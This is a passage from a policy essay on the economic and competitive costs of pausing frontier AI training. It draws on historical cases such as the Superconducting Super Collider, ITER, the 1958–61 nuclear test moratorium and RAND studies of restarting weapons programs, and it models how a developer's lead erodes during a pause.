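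### The Superconducting Super Collider

Governments have abandoned much larger investments than a few weeks of training. One was the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that the US Department of Energy was building in a 54-mile circular tunnel near Waxahachie, Texas. Physicists wanted to collide protons at 40 trillion electronvolts, far more energy than any machine had reached, and local politicians looked forward to 15,000 jobs.

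Congress funded the Superconducting Super Collider one year at a time. In 1992, the House voted to end the project, but the Senate rescued it. On June 24, 1993, the House again voted to end it, by 280 to 150 (American Institute of Physics, *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider*, 1993), and the Senate again voted to continue it. Normally, a committee from both chambers would have settled the difference, and the collider might have survived as before.

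This time the collider's opponents forced another vote. On October 19 a supporter, John Myers, tried to prevent it with a procedural motion and lost 159 to 264. The House then voted 282 to 143 to instruct its negotiators to terminate the project. Two days later the conference committee did so in a two-hour meeting. *It's Over* (American Institute of Physics, 1993) quotes Senator J. Bennett Johnston, one of the collider's main defenders, as saying, "It cannot be revived." President Clinton reluctantly signed the bill on October 29.

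By then the government had spent about $2 billion, the project was one-fifth complete, and its projected cost had reached $11 billion. Critics complained that its managers could not track their spending accurately and repeatedly cited the lack of foreign money, according to the American Institute of Physics. The Department of Energy had hoped for about $1.7 billion from other countries, mainly Japan, but Japan never committed itself. Foreign governments were unlikely to pay for a machine that Congress might cancel, and Congress disliked paying for it without their support, so each had reason to wait for the other.

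Stopping the collider saved nothing at first, because the $640 million that the spending bill had set aside for it that year went toward dismantling it, as Deseret News reported in *Clinton Reluctantly Kills Super Collider Project* (1993). About 2,000 people lost their jobs at the laboratory. Some of the physicists moved to other accelerators, and others left the field. Workers filled in the shafts, and the tunnel flooded. Ellis County took over the main site and struggled for years to sell it. One group of investors hoped to turn it into a data center, but a chemical company bought it in 2012.

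Opponents within physics had argued that the collider was taking money from other research. Ending it did not increase funding for other areas of physics, according to the American Physical Society's *Congress Cancels Funding for the SSC*. The cancellation mainly benefited the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. That collider was now the only proposed machine of its kind. The United States agreed in 1997 to contribute $531 million to it, and physicists there discovered the Higgs boson in 2012.

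Particle physicists eventually got much of what they had wanted, but on another continent and about a decade later than planned. They still don't have the collision energy they had planned for, because the Large Hadron Collider was designed for 14 trillion electronvolts, about a third of what the Texas machine would have reached. For the American program, the loss is close to permanent. The United States could in principle dig another tunnel, but nobody has seriously tried.

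Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider after spending billions of dollars, while thousands of people were still working on it. Legislators may also abandon a paused AI lab, though the collider doesn't show how likely that is, because Congress was cutting a budget and never meant to pause the work. A halted lab would find it even harder to defend its budget, because it would have no progress to show.

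### ITER, which the United States left and rejoined

ITER is an international project to show that nuclear fusion can produce useful amounts of energy. Europe, Japan, Russia and the United States began its detailed design in 1992 as equal partners. By 1998 they had designed a reactor that would cost about $10 billion. Congress, which had already cut American fusion research by about a third, refused to fund another phase of the design, and the United States withdrew by 1999.

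The San Diego office closed, but the other two kept working. Europe, Japan and Russia redesigned the reactor to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power, down from 1,500, at roughly half the cost. They finished in 2001 and began negotiating where to build it. In January 2003 President Bush announced that the United States would rejoin. China joined at about the same time, followed by South Korea and later India.

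The Americans returned on good terms. Under the 2006 agreement, Europe, which hosts the reactor in France, pays five-elevenths of the construction cost. The United States pays one-eleventh, mostly by supplying components, and has the same access to the resulting technology as the other members. It had lost its design office and most of its say over the redesign, but it had also avoided several years of costs. The cheaper reactor also met one of the main American objections to the original plan.

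The United States could rejoin because its partners had kept the project going and still wanted American money. None of them expected to gain a large commercial lead over the United States while it was away. In frontier AI, a country that left for four years might find its former partners much less willing to share. If the joint lab had also stopped work, there would be no ongoing project to rejoin. If a large member withdrew during a pause, the others would have to pay more to maintain a lab that was producing nothing, and they might well leave too.

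### Protecting the money

One safeguard is to commit funding for several years at once. The ITER agreement bars members from leaving during its first ten years, and a member that withdraws later still owes its share of construction costs. The agreement did not guarantee prompt payment, however. In December 2007, about a year after the United States signed it, Congress approved $10.7 million of the $160 million the administration had requested for ITER. Larger payments resumed the next year, and the project survived the gap because six other members were paying.

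CERN's members cut its budget in the 1990s, after Germany pressed for savings, but let it borrow so that it could keep building the Large Hadron Collider. A treaty makes it harder for a government to withdraw, but it can't force a legislature to approve the money on time. A joint AI lab would therefore also need reserves or permission to borrow.

Putting the money aside in advance gives stronger protection. In 1990 the House considered a bill to create a Treasury fund for the Super Collider, which would have held federal money together with contributions from Texas and foreign governments (Voteview, *101st Congress &gt; House &gt; Vote 453*). But the fund would have relied on Congress for new money, and the collider had received only a fraction of what it needed when it was cancelled. A fund can protect a program through a pause only if it holds enough money for the whole pause before the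 pause begins.

With escrow, an independent holder keeps the money and releases it only under agreed conditions. The hypothetical developer above would need $18 billion in escrow to cover a twelve-month pause if its revenue held steady, and $25 billion if revenue fell by 5 percent a month. Investors would probably resent leaving so much money unused, so a company might accept the requirement only if its rivals faced it too. The release conditions also need care, because if the developer could draw on the money just by declaring a pause, it might declare one whenever it ran short of cash.

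A developer could also reduce the payments by writing pause clauses into its contracts. Anthropic already has a similar option in its contract with SpaceX, which supplies it with computing capacity for $1.25 billion a month. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. If Anthropic gave notice on the first day of a pause, it would pay about $3.75 billion more before the contract ended.

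However, ending a contract also means giving up the chips, which may be hard to replace when training resumes. A true pause clause would let the developer stop or reduce its payments while the supplier held the capacity for it, or let the supplier rent the capacity to others for a fixed period and then return it. Suppliers would charge for this because they have borrowed heavily to build data centers, and their lenders count on customers who must pay regardless. The clause would cost least for a single developer that paused during a shortage, because the supplier could quickly find another customer. In a joint pause, many developers would invoke their clauses at once, and suppliers might be unable to absorb the loss.

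## Rivals who catch up

A rival may overtake a developer during a pause even if the developer keeps its staff, chips and funding. A developer's lead is the number of months a rival would need to match its current abilities. The developer can return to its previous level of ability by spending money, but to regain a lost lead it must improve faster than rivals that are also spending heavily.

### How a pause uses up a lead

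The basic calculation is a subtraction:

lead after the pause = lead before it − (length of the pause × rivals' relative speed)

Relative speed is the rivals' rate of progress during the pause divided by the leader's rate before it. If a developer with a three-month lead pauses alone for two months and the relative speed is 1, it comes back one month ahead. If the relative speed is 1.5, the rivals close three months of the gap in that time and the lead is gone. A negative remaining lead means that a rival is in front.

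Any restart time counts as part of the pause, because rivals keep making progress during it. Researchers who join a competitor shorten the lead further. They can't lawfully take files with them, but if they remember that an approach failed, they can save their new employer an expensive training run.

| Two-month pause by a developer three months ahead | Lead afterward |
|---|---|
| Unilateral, rival at the leader's old speed | 1 month |
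| The same, but the leader needs another month to restart | None |
| Unilateral, rival hires the leader's staff and moves 25% faster | Half a month |
| The same, and a leaked method saves the rival half a month | None |
| Unilateral, rival at half speed because it mostly copies the leader | 2 months |
| Joint, both restart equally fast | 3 months |
| Joint, rival restarts a month sooner | 2 months |

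A joint pause roughly preserves the lead because all participants stop, but only if they can check on one another. A participant that trains in secret gains as much as it would from a rival's unilateral pause.

The half-speed case matters because some developers rely on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They would slow down once they had no stronger model to copy. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) thinks that Chinese companies have started to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. But a paused leader that keeps selling its existing models gives rivals something to learn from until they match it.

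A lead of a given length is also a larger advantage when progress is fast. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates that the length of the software tasks models can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a developer three months ahead can handle tasks 68 percent longer than its rival can. The difference would be 30 percent if the doubling time were eight months, and 183 percent if it were two. A pause that starts late, when AI is speeding up AI research, therefore gives up more ability per month than an early one.

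### How large the gaps are

Estimates of the current gaps differ according to who is compared and on what test.

| Comparison | Gap | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model (Chinese) and best public closed model, December 2026 | 93 days | General index of ability (Raschka) |
| Best American open-weight model and best public closed model, December 2026 | 177 days | The same index (Raschka) |
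| Open and closed models, September 2026 | About 4.4 months | Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) |
| Open and closed models in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Hacking ability (Epoch AI) |
| Leading US developers | Rarely more than a few months | Dario Amodei's judgment |
| US and Chinese models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Dario Amodei's judgment |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking an open model's score and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's developer published the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day every day afterward because Kimi's score didn't change. A gap measured this way shrinks suddenly at each new release, so a governing body that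 checked it on the wrong day could misjudge a lead by a month or more.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to data from METR, an organization that tests AI models, and found that open models were improving 1.4 times as fast as closed ones. The length of task they can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would draw level in about 11 months. If all the closed developers paused for two months, open models would draw level about six months after the pause began. That is almost five months sooner, because closed models improve more slowly and would have little chance to rebuild their lead.

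There are good reasons to doubt that open models are gaining so steadily. Raschka found gaps at release of 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 95 days for Kimi K3 in 2026, which show no clear trend. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against comparing models from different years on one set of tests, because every test suits the models of its own period.

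Public models may also be a poor guide to developers' private ones. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models. The same could be true in China. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told reporters it was "arrogant and foolish" to assume that Americans had the best models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The two estimates from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, may draw on inside knowledge, but he also has an interest in how close the race appears.

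The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on November 17, less than seven weeks after the second of OpenAI's 2026 pauses ended. This is weak evidence that pausing does little harm to a developer's competitive position, because nobody knows where OpenAI would have ranked if it had kept training, and a ranking doesn't show how many months separate the first model from the second. Some of the harm may also come later. 刘 (2026) reported in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that Altman said the August pause would affect later releases and not the next one.

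### Whether to pause alone

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, even if other developers did not pause. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would also be less able to do safety research on frontier models and would have less influence over the industry. Anthropic had hoped in 2023 that rivals and governments would adopt similar rules, but few had. Under the new policy, it would consider delaying development if it was in the lead and judged the risk of catastrophe significant.

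The argument about pace is sound but incomplete. Every leading developer can make it, and if each believes it is more careful than the others, none will stop first.

Anthropic did slow down later that year without being obliged to. It put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build more capable ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive argues that developers must slow down, but calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

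A full six-week stop would use up half of Anthropic's lead over a rival three months behind. The actual loss is probably smaller, since the delay covers only pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this, which makes it hard for rivals to respond by slowing down too.

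Another commenter there, RogerDearnaley, explained why a cautious company might refuse to stop alone. Suppose AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if the cautious company builds it quickly, and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. Stopping for good then looks like a bad bet. A temporary pause may not be, because the company could return still ahead and better prepared. If a pause raised its own chance of success to 90 percent, and q is the probability that it would lose the race by pausing, the overall chance of success would be:

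0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.6 × q = 0.9 − 0.3q

This is better than 80 percent as long as q is below one-third. A company with a six-month lead could probably pause for two months on these terms, while one with a three-month lead could not pause for six. The percentages are guesses, but they show that the size of the lead can determine whether a pause makes sense, even for people who agree about the danger.

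The surgical pause, in which a leader deliberately uses up its lead on safety research, follows the same reasoning. In *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander admits that the leader might not know when its models are about to become dangerous or how large its lead is, and reports that supporters of the idea recommend caution about both. Caution makes a great difference to the length of the pause. To return before its rivals draw level, a leader can pause for at most:

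longest safe pause = lead ÷ rivals' relative speed − restart time

A leader that needs one month to restart could pause for eleven months without losing its lead if it is twelve months ahead and rivals move at its own speed. If it is three months ahead and rivals move 1.4 times as fast, it could pause for about five weeks. The gaps in the table above are consistent with either case. A leader that planned a surgical pause for most of a year could therefore lose its lead within weeks, and one that shortened the pause to prevent this might have too little time for useful research.

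Nora Belrose, whose objections *Pause For Thought* summarizes, expects a pause in some countries to speed up rivals elsewhere. Governments that had not paused would invest more to get ahead while they could, and the researchers who cared least about safety would move to laboratories in those countries or work for them remotely. As those laboratories caught up, political pressure to end the pause would grow, and developers would restart in a hurry, whatever the state of safety research. In the same debate, Zach Stein-Perlman made a similar point about the United States noticing that China was close behind.

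Most of these predictions depend on outsiders having the chips to take advantage of a pause. Alexander replies that governments could negotiate a treaty now and sign only if enough others did, so nobody would have to give up a lead to try for a joint pause. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, agrees with Amodei in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the American lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Some precautions use very little of that lead. Alexander's later *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety testing adds about 1 percent to the cost of training a model, including delays.

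### Stopping at a shared threshold

OpenAI would rather have common rules than pause alone. Siddiqui reported that Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals at a staff meeting in September 2026. Days later, he said that putting safety first would have a cost but be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) sets out OpenAI's case for mandatory national rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

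OpenAI's fullest proposal is *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on November 30. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to relax those limits as safety methods improve. Before crossing each threshold of ability, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. For the first threshold, it would have to show that it can reliably monitor what its model is doing. Altman and Brockman would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

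OpenAI's post says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Shared standards would spare cautious developers that disadvantage. But Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, points out that the post gives no number for the first threshold, no timetable and no means of enforcement, and never mentions government. Perplexity is also hard to compare between developers, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because the company measures them on its own private code.

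Even with those gaps filled, a shared threshold would not protect a lead the way a joint pause does, because developers would stop at the same level of ability rather than on the same date, and the leader would get there first. If it arrives three months early and needs two months to demonstrate its safeguards, its rivals spend those two months catching up. They might then copy the safeguards and pass the threshold with hardly any wait. The leader can avoid this by preparing its evidence before it reaches the threshold, which OpenAI would probably welcome. Otherwise the scheme works like a series of short unilateral pauses for whoever is in front, and the leader has a reason to argue for a higher threshold.

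### Whether a paused program can catch up

A pause may delay progress by less than its own length, because the new chips and untested ideas that build up during it could produce a sudden jump when it ends. People in the pause debate call the stored-up hardware a compute overhang.

A leader that pauses alone can regain some of its lead afterwards by using the chips and ideas it accumulated during the pause, since its rivals have already put theirs to use. Suppose a developer eight months ahead pauses for six and resumes two months ahead. If its stock of chips and ideas let it quickly recover three months of progress, its lead would grow to five months. But it could do this only if it had kept taking deliveries of chips and the terms of the pause had let its researchers keep working.

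In a joint pause, every developer has an overhang, and the former leader's may not be the largest. A follower benefits if the leader's methods spread during the pause, through publications or people who change jobs. Two developers with the same methods would then differ mainly in how many chips they had and how quickly their teams could use them. Between countries, this might favor the United States. Anthropic has argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. But a long enough pause would give China time to build its own chip factories.

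A strong rebound would weaken both the case that pauses do lasting damage and the case for pausing. If a developer made up a year's lost progress in three months, the pause would have delayed dangerous AI by only about three months. Safety researchers would have had a quiet year, then three months in which models improved four or five times as fast as usual.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

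The nuclear powers once tried a joint pause without inspections, and one of them turned out to be much readier to end it.

In March 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and challenged the United States and Britain to do the same. In August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva. All three countries rushed to test before that date. The Soviet Union set off two more bombs in the first days of November, and then all three stopped.

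No treaty required either side to continue the pause in nuclear testing. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not test unless the West did. Both sides kept designing weapons. Los Alamos also ran several dozen experiments that released almost no nuclear energy, to check that warheads would not explode in an accident.

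Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists on July 10, 1961, that they would resume nuclear testing that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, objected in a note, but Khrushchev overruled him. The first test took place on September 1, less than eight weeks after his announcement. By the end of the year the Soviet Union had carried out 59 tests, including a 50-megaton explosion, the largest ever.

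The United States was ready for little more than small underground tests. President Kennedy ordered those on September 5, and the first took place ten days later. Atmospheric tests needed ships, aircraft, instruments and a Pacific island, which Britain eventually lent. Kennedy ordered preparations in early November, and the tests began on April 25, 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union had resumed. Some of that delay came from Kennedy's political reluctance to test in the atmosphere.

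| Year | American tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 and 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |

Including British and French tests, the world total for 1962 was 178, the most in any year. That fits the claim that work accumulates during a pause, since both sides had almost three years of untested designs, though the worsening Cold War gave them other reasons to test. The Soviet head start of a few months did not reverse the overall balance, because the United States had nearly ten times as many warheads. An AI developer's position depends more on its newest model, so a head start of the same length could matter much more.

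In a televised address in March 1962, Kennedy said the country should never again offer a moratorium without inspections. He also said it could not rely on keeping its laboratories on standby, because good scientists would not go on preparing for an experiment that might never take place.

The 1963 treaty dealt with the second problem by leaving part of the work legal. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. In return for supporting it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for a vigorous underground program, well-funded laboratories that could keep their scientists, better means of detecting foreign tests, and the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly. To preserve that ability, the government kept Johnston Atoll in the Pacific ready as a test site, along with aircraft full of instruments. Scientists used the aircraft to study solar eclipses,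 which also gave the crews practice. Congress stopped paying for the atoll's standby role in 1993.

By then the United States had also given up underground tests. Since the 1990s, its policy has generally been to stay able to resume them within two to three years, a much longer lead time than in 1961. The George W. Bush administration tried to cut this to 18 months, but opponents objected that preparing to test sooner would make other countries think the United States intended to test. Participants in a joint AI pause would have the same problem. A developer that kept a cluster and a training team ready would lose less if another participant broke the agreement, but it would look to the others much like a developer planning to break it first.

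## What restarting large technical programs has cost

Anyone who halts a program can choose how much of it to maintain. In a cold stop, the team disperses and the owner stores, sells or abandons the equipment. In warm standby, the owner pays a core team and key suppliers to stay ready and keeps the equipment in working order. A cold stop costs little until someone wants to restart the program, whereas warm standby costs money every month and brings little benefit if work never resumes.

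No frontier AI program has stopped for as long as a year, so the best evidence on whether to pause one comes from reactor, submarine and military aircraft programs. Official auditors and RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US armed forces, have examined several of these programs.

### A reactor, a submarine and a fighter that went cold

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, began building two reactors at Watts Bar, Tennessee, in 1973. It stopped work on both in 1985 while it dealt with regulators' concerns about all its nuclear plants, according to TVA's *Watts Bar 2 White Paper*. It resumed work on the first reactor in 1990 and had it running by 1996. Work on the second did not resume until 2007, when TVA's board approved a five-year plan to finish it.

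TVA had already spent about $1.5 billion on Watts Bar Unit 2, according to Industrial Info Resources' *TVA Receives License for Watts Bar Unit 2*. In 2007 it estimated that finishing the reactor would cost about $1 billion, then raised the estimate to $2.5 billion within months. The Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Watts Bar cost rises but new reactor expected online by June* later put the cost at $4.7 billion. The reactor began commercial operation in October 2016, four years late.

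Industrial Info Resources reported that the Watts Bar reactor was about 80 percent complete when work stopped. ENR's *TVA Resets Watts Bar Nuclear Plant Work After Cost, Schedule Overruns* described it as 70 percent finished in April 2012, and TVA (2013) put it at approximately 80 percent in August 2013. After six years of renewed work, the reported figure was back where it had started. These figures may not all measure the same thing, but either TVA had overestimated how much of the reactor was complete, or much of the earlier work no longer counted toward completion.

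TVA's inspector general blamed the overrun on poor project set-up and ineffective oversight by managers, according to Power Magazine's *Project Set-Up Issues Behind Chronic Watts Bar 2 Cost Overruns, Delays*. The article also reports that TVA admitted it had mistakenly planned the work using lessons from Browns Ferry 1, a reactor of a different type that it restarted in 2007. The reactor next door, which TVA had finished eleven years before that restart, was the same type as Watts Bar 2 and would have been a better guide. An AI developer could make a similar mistake if it used its experience of a two-week pause to plan its return from a year-long one.

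Not all of the overrun is a restart cost, since managers can also mishandle a project that was never halted. TVA's chief executive attributed part of the last $200 million increase to new safety requirements after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, though WPLN pointed out that TVA had already used that explanation for an increase in 2012. Even at $4.7 billion, finishing the old reactor cost far less than building a new one.

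Britain's Astute submarine program suffered from a gap in design work. Britain designed its previous class of nuclear submarines, the Vanguards, in the 1980s and did not order the first Astutes until 1997. The shipyard had kept many of its production workers because it was still completing the last Vanguard, but its designers had not worked on a new nuclear submarine for about a decade. The Astute's design cost 112 percent more than planned and took 84 percent longer, according to RAND's *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007). The designers also fell too far behind to give the builders the drawings they needed, which raised construction costs.

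*Learning from Experience*, a later RAND study by Schank, Lacroix and colleagues, examined what had gone wrong. Industry and the Ministry of Defence had both greatly underestimated the effect of the gap, according to a summary on the website NR-HA. They had also underestimated the effect of handing some of the ministry's responsibilities to industry at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the overrun the gap caused. Submarine programs can also overrun without a gap. The design of the US Navy's Seawolf submarine overran by 212 percent in cost and 107 percent in time, although American designers had worked on one nuclear submarine after another since the 1950s.

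In the third case, production never restarted. In 2009 the Pentagon decided to stop buying the F-22 stealth fighter at 187 aircraft. Congress wanted to know what it would cost to preserve the option of building more. RAND calculated in *Retaining F-22A Tooling* (2011) that keeping all the production tools, mostly in shipping containers, would cost an extra $17 million and then about $150,000 a year. Preparing to restart production a few years later would cost $307 million.

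If production had continued without a break, another 75 aircraft would have cost an average of $183 million each. After a gap of at least two and a half years, RAND expected them to cost $233 million each, partly because the factories would have to build up production slowly again. Over 75 aircraft, the difference is about $3.7 billion, twelve times the cost of preparing to restart.

The Air Force kept the tools, and about 95 percent of them were still available when it priced a restart for Congress in 2016. By then it expected start-up costs of $9.9 billion, about thirty times RAND's figure. Rogoway and Trevithick (2018), in *Here’s The F-22 Production Restart Study The USAF Has Kept Secret*, obtained the assessment and published its breakdown:

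- $5.8 billion to redesign four subsystems, including the radar and the engine, which nobody made any longer
- $1.2 billion to check and approve suppliers of parts and materials again
- $0.2 billion to refurbish the tools
- $2.7 billion for other restart and government costs

The factories that made the F-22 had closed or were working on other aircraft. Air Force Secretary Heather Wilson said in 2017 that restarting production would be "very expensive" and that the service had no plans to do so, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Air Force has no plans to restart the F-22*.

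Rogoway and Trevithick suspect that the Air Force had made up its mind before it began the assessment. The Air Force repeatedly worried that new F-22s would take money from the F-35, a newer fighter, and it never considered whether the two aircraft could share parts or suppliers. One of the four redesigns was only an allowance for problems it had not yet found. But even without the redesigns, the start-up cost would have been $4.1 billion. The Air Force had saved its tools, but they account for only about 2 percent of the estimate, and it no longer had much of what it needed to use them.

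### A bomber and a design team that stayed warm

President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in June 1977. A month earlier, the program office's estimate was $22.8 billion for 244 aircraft, according to GAO's *Cost Estimates of the B-1 Aircraft Program* (1977). But much of the work continued. The Pentagon kept test-flying the four prototypes (*A Tale of Two Bombers*, Air & Space Forces Magazine), and engineers kept developing the electronics meant to protect the plane from enemy radar. Rockwell, the manufacturer, stored its special tools at its own expense.

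President Reagan revived the B-1 bomber in October 1981, ordering 100 of a modified version, the B-1B. GAO reported that the Pentagon expected few problems because of the earlier work. Rockwell delivered the first B-1B in 1985. According to *Reconstituting a Production Capability* (Birkler, 1993), Rockwell had spent about $10 million on storing the tools and estimated that this saved about $1 billion. Nobody can check that estimate, and Rockwell had an incentive to overstate it, but even a tenth of that saving would have been about ten times the cost of storage.

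The worst trouble came from the defensive electronics, although work on them had never stopped. When the program restarted, the Air Force asked for a system that covered more types of radar, and the result fell short of the contract. In 1987, GAO told Congress that a fix would cost about $400 million. GAO's *Strategic Bombers* (1989) put the necessary redesign at $1 billion, in a program that had already cost about $31 billion. A team that has stayed in practice can still fail if its customer asks for something much harder when work resumes. An AI developer would face the same risk if it had to meet new safety standards and build a more capable model at the same time.

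The US Navy considered warm standby before a gap in submarine design work. By 2007 its shipyards had nearly finished designing the Virginia class, and they did not expect to start designing another class until about 2014. RAND modeled what would happen if a yard let its designers and engineers go and then hired again. It made separate estimates for the two yards that could do the work, Electric Boat and Newport News. Each estimate assumed that the yard would design the whole submarine, which should take 15 years and 35 million hours of labor.

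RAND modeled how the workforce would change as people joined, gained experience, left or retired. A yard that shed its designers would have to rebuild with novices, who work more slowly and need experienced colleagues to train them. At Electric Boat, letting the workforce shrink to match existing orders would delay the new submarine by about three years. Keeping 800 designers and engineers would prevent the delay and reduce the total cost from $3.9 billion to $3.5 billion, including their pay during the gap. Newport News had less other design work, so it would need to keep 1,050. That would avoid a delay of about seven years and cut the total from $5.8 billion to $3.7 billion.

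These savings are modeled, and part of them depends on the assumption that every 1 percent of delay adds 1 percent to the cost. RAND also had to assume that the people on standby would keep their skills. Both yards believed that designers began to lose their ability to design new submarines after more than a year of supporting existing ones. John Schank, the study's lead author, said that standby "can't be just a make-work exercise" (Glass, 2007, *Study suggests Navy speed up sub work*).

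RAND therefore suggested avoiding the gap by starting the next design early and spreading the same work over 20 years, so that the designers would have a real submarine to work on. By its estimate, this would save a further 17 percent at Electric Boat and 22 percent at Newport News. Schank said the Navy had already accepted the advice. An AI developer could similarly slow its work for longer instead of stopping it, as long as slower progress would still serve the purpose of the pause.

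### The cases side by side

The costs in the table cover different things. The Watts Bar 2 figures are for finishing the reactor, while the F-22 figure covers only start-up. The two B-1 figures can't be used to measure an overrun, because the second is for fewer than half as many planes, with a changed design, and reflects several years of high inflation.

| Program | Gap | What remained | Estimated cost | Actual cost | Delay | Main cause of cost |
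|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watts Bar 2 (cold) | 22 years | A partly built reactor | $2.5 billion | $4.7 billion | 4 years | Poor planning and oversight |
| Astute (partly cold) | About 10 years between designs | A working shipyard | Original design budget | 112% over budget | Design took 84% longer | Lack of design practice, and duties moved to industry |
| F-22 (cold, tools stored) | About 4 years when priced | 95% of the tools | $9.9 billion for start-up | No restart | 5 years of start-up work | Redesigning outdated subsystems |
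| B-1 (warm) | 4 years | Prototypes, electronics work, tools | $22.8 billion for 244 (1977) | About $31 billion for 100 | Electronics still inadequate in 1989 | More ambitious electronics |
| US submarine designers (warm) | About 6 years, planned | 800 or 1,050 staff | $3.5 or $3.7 billion, against $3.9 or $5.8 billion without standby | Modeled only | None, against 3 or 7 years without standby | Paying staff during the gap |

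The warm programs did better on the whole, but there were only two, and one was only modeled. Rockwell had also never opened a full B-1 production line, so it had less to lose than Lockheed did when F-22 production ended.

Birkler's RAND study covers a broader and more encouraging set of cases. It collected figures on 11 aircraft and missile programs, seven of which had stopped and restarted. In the two programs with usable data, preparing to restart took about 10 percent of the original program's one-time labor. The first aircraft built after a restart took roughly half the production labor of the very first one. Delivery took about three years from contract signing, one or two years less than the first time.

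These production lines had actually closed, whereas the studies of forgetting described earlier had to extrapolate from slow periods. On average, the first aircraft after the restart took as much production labor as about the eleventh aircraft in the original run, so a factory that had built hundreds was back near the beginning of its learning curve. Labor per aircraft also fell more slowly the second time, by 12 percent for each doubling of output instead of 20 percent. According to the manufacturers RAND consulted, most of the loss happened in the first year or two, and a longer gap made little further difference.

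RAND asked the manufacturers what they would want preserved in case they restarted a program. They listed 40 items, including drawings, test procedures, supplier lists and full-size models. They considered 26 of these essential, and only three of those, all tools or gauges, were expensive to keep. RAND advised companies to film the assembly work, interview key staff and assume that almost none of the original people would return.

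### When standby is worth paying for

An owner that cares only about money should pay for standby when

monthly standby cost × expected months < chance of a restart × restart cost saved

The left side is what the owner expects to spend on staying ready, and the right side is what it expects to save by doing so. It saves nothing if the program never resumes.

Electric Boat's figures show how the rule works. Keeping 800 designers and engineers would cost about $100 million a year above the cost of existing work, or $8.3 million a month. RAND's total of $600 million therefore represents about 72 months. With standby, the new design itself would cost $2.9 billion, which is the $3.5 billion total minus the $600 million. Without standby it would cost $3.9 billion, so standby saves $1 billion. The rule becomes:

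$8.3 million × 72 < chance of a restart × $1 billion

Keeping Electric Boat's designers on standby was worthwhile only if the chance of a new submarine was above 60 percent. RAND treated the new submarine as certain because the Navy's old ones were wearing out.

The same calculation gives a threshold of about 30 percent at Newport News, where rebuilding would have been harder. The thresholds for stored tools are much lower. The F-22 tools that the Air Force needed only for new production had cost $194 million. Assuming they would cost the same to replace, spending $17 million to keep them makes sense if the chance of a restart is above 9 percent. On Rockwell's figures, the threshold for the B-1 tools was 1 percent. Even an owner that doubts it will ever resume should usually keep the equipment and records, and spend its time deciding whether to keep the staff.

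Keeping a production line running during a pause can also cost more than closing and restarting it. In Birkler's example of the M-1 tank, restoring a closed line would have cost about $1 billion. Keeping the line open at its lowest practical rate, ten tanks a month at $5 million each, would have cost the Army the same amount after 20 months, for tanks it didn't need. For several kinds of weapons, RAND's rough break-even point for keeping a line active was one to two years. For a longer gap, it was cheaper to close the line carefully and pay a small team to look after it.

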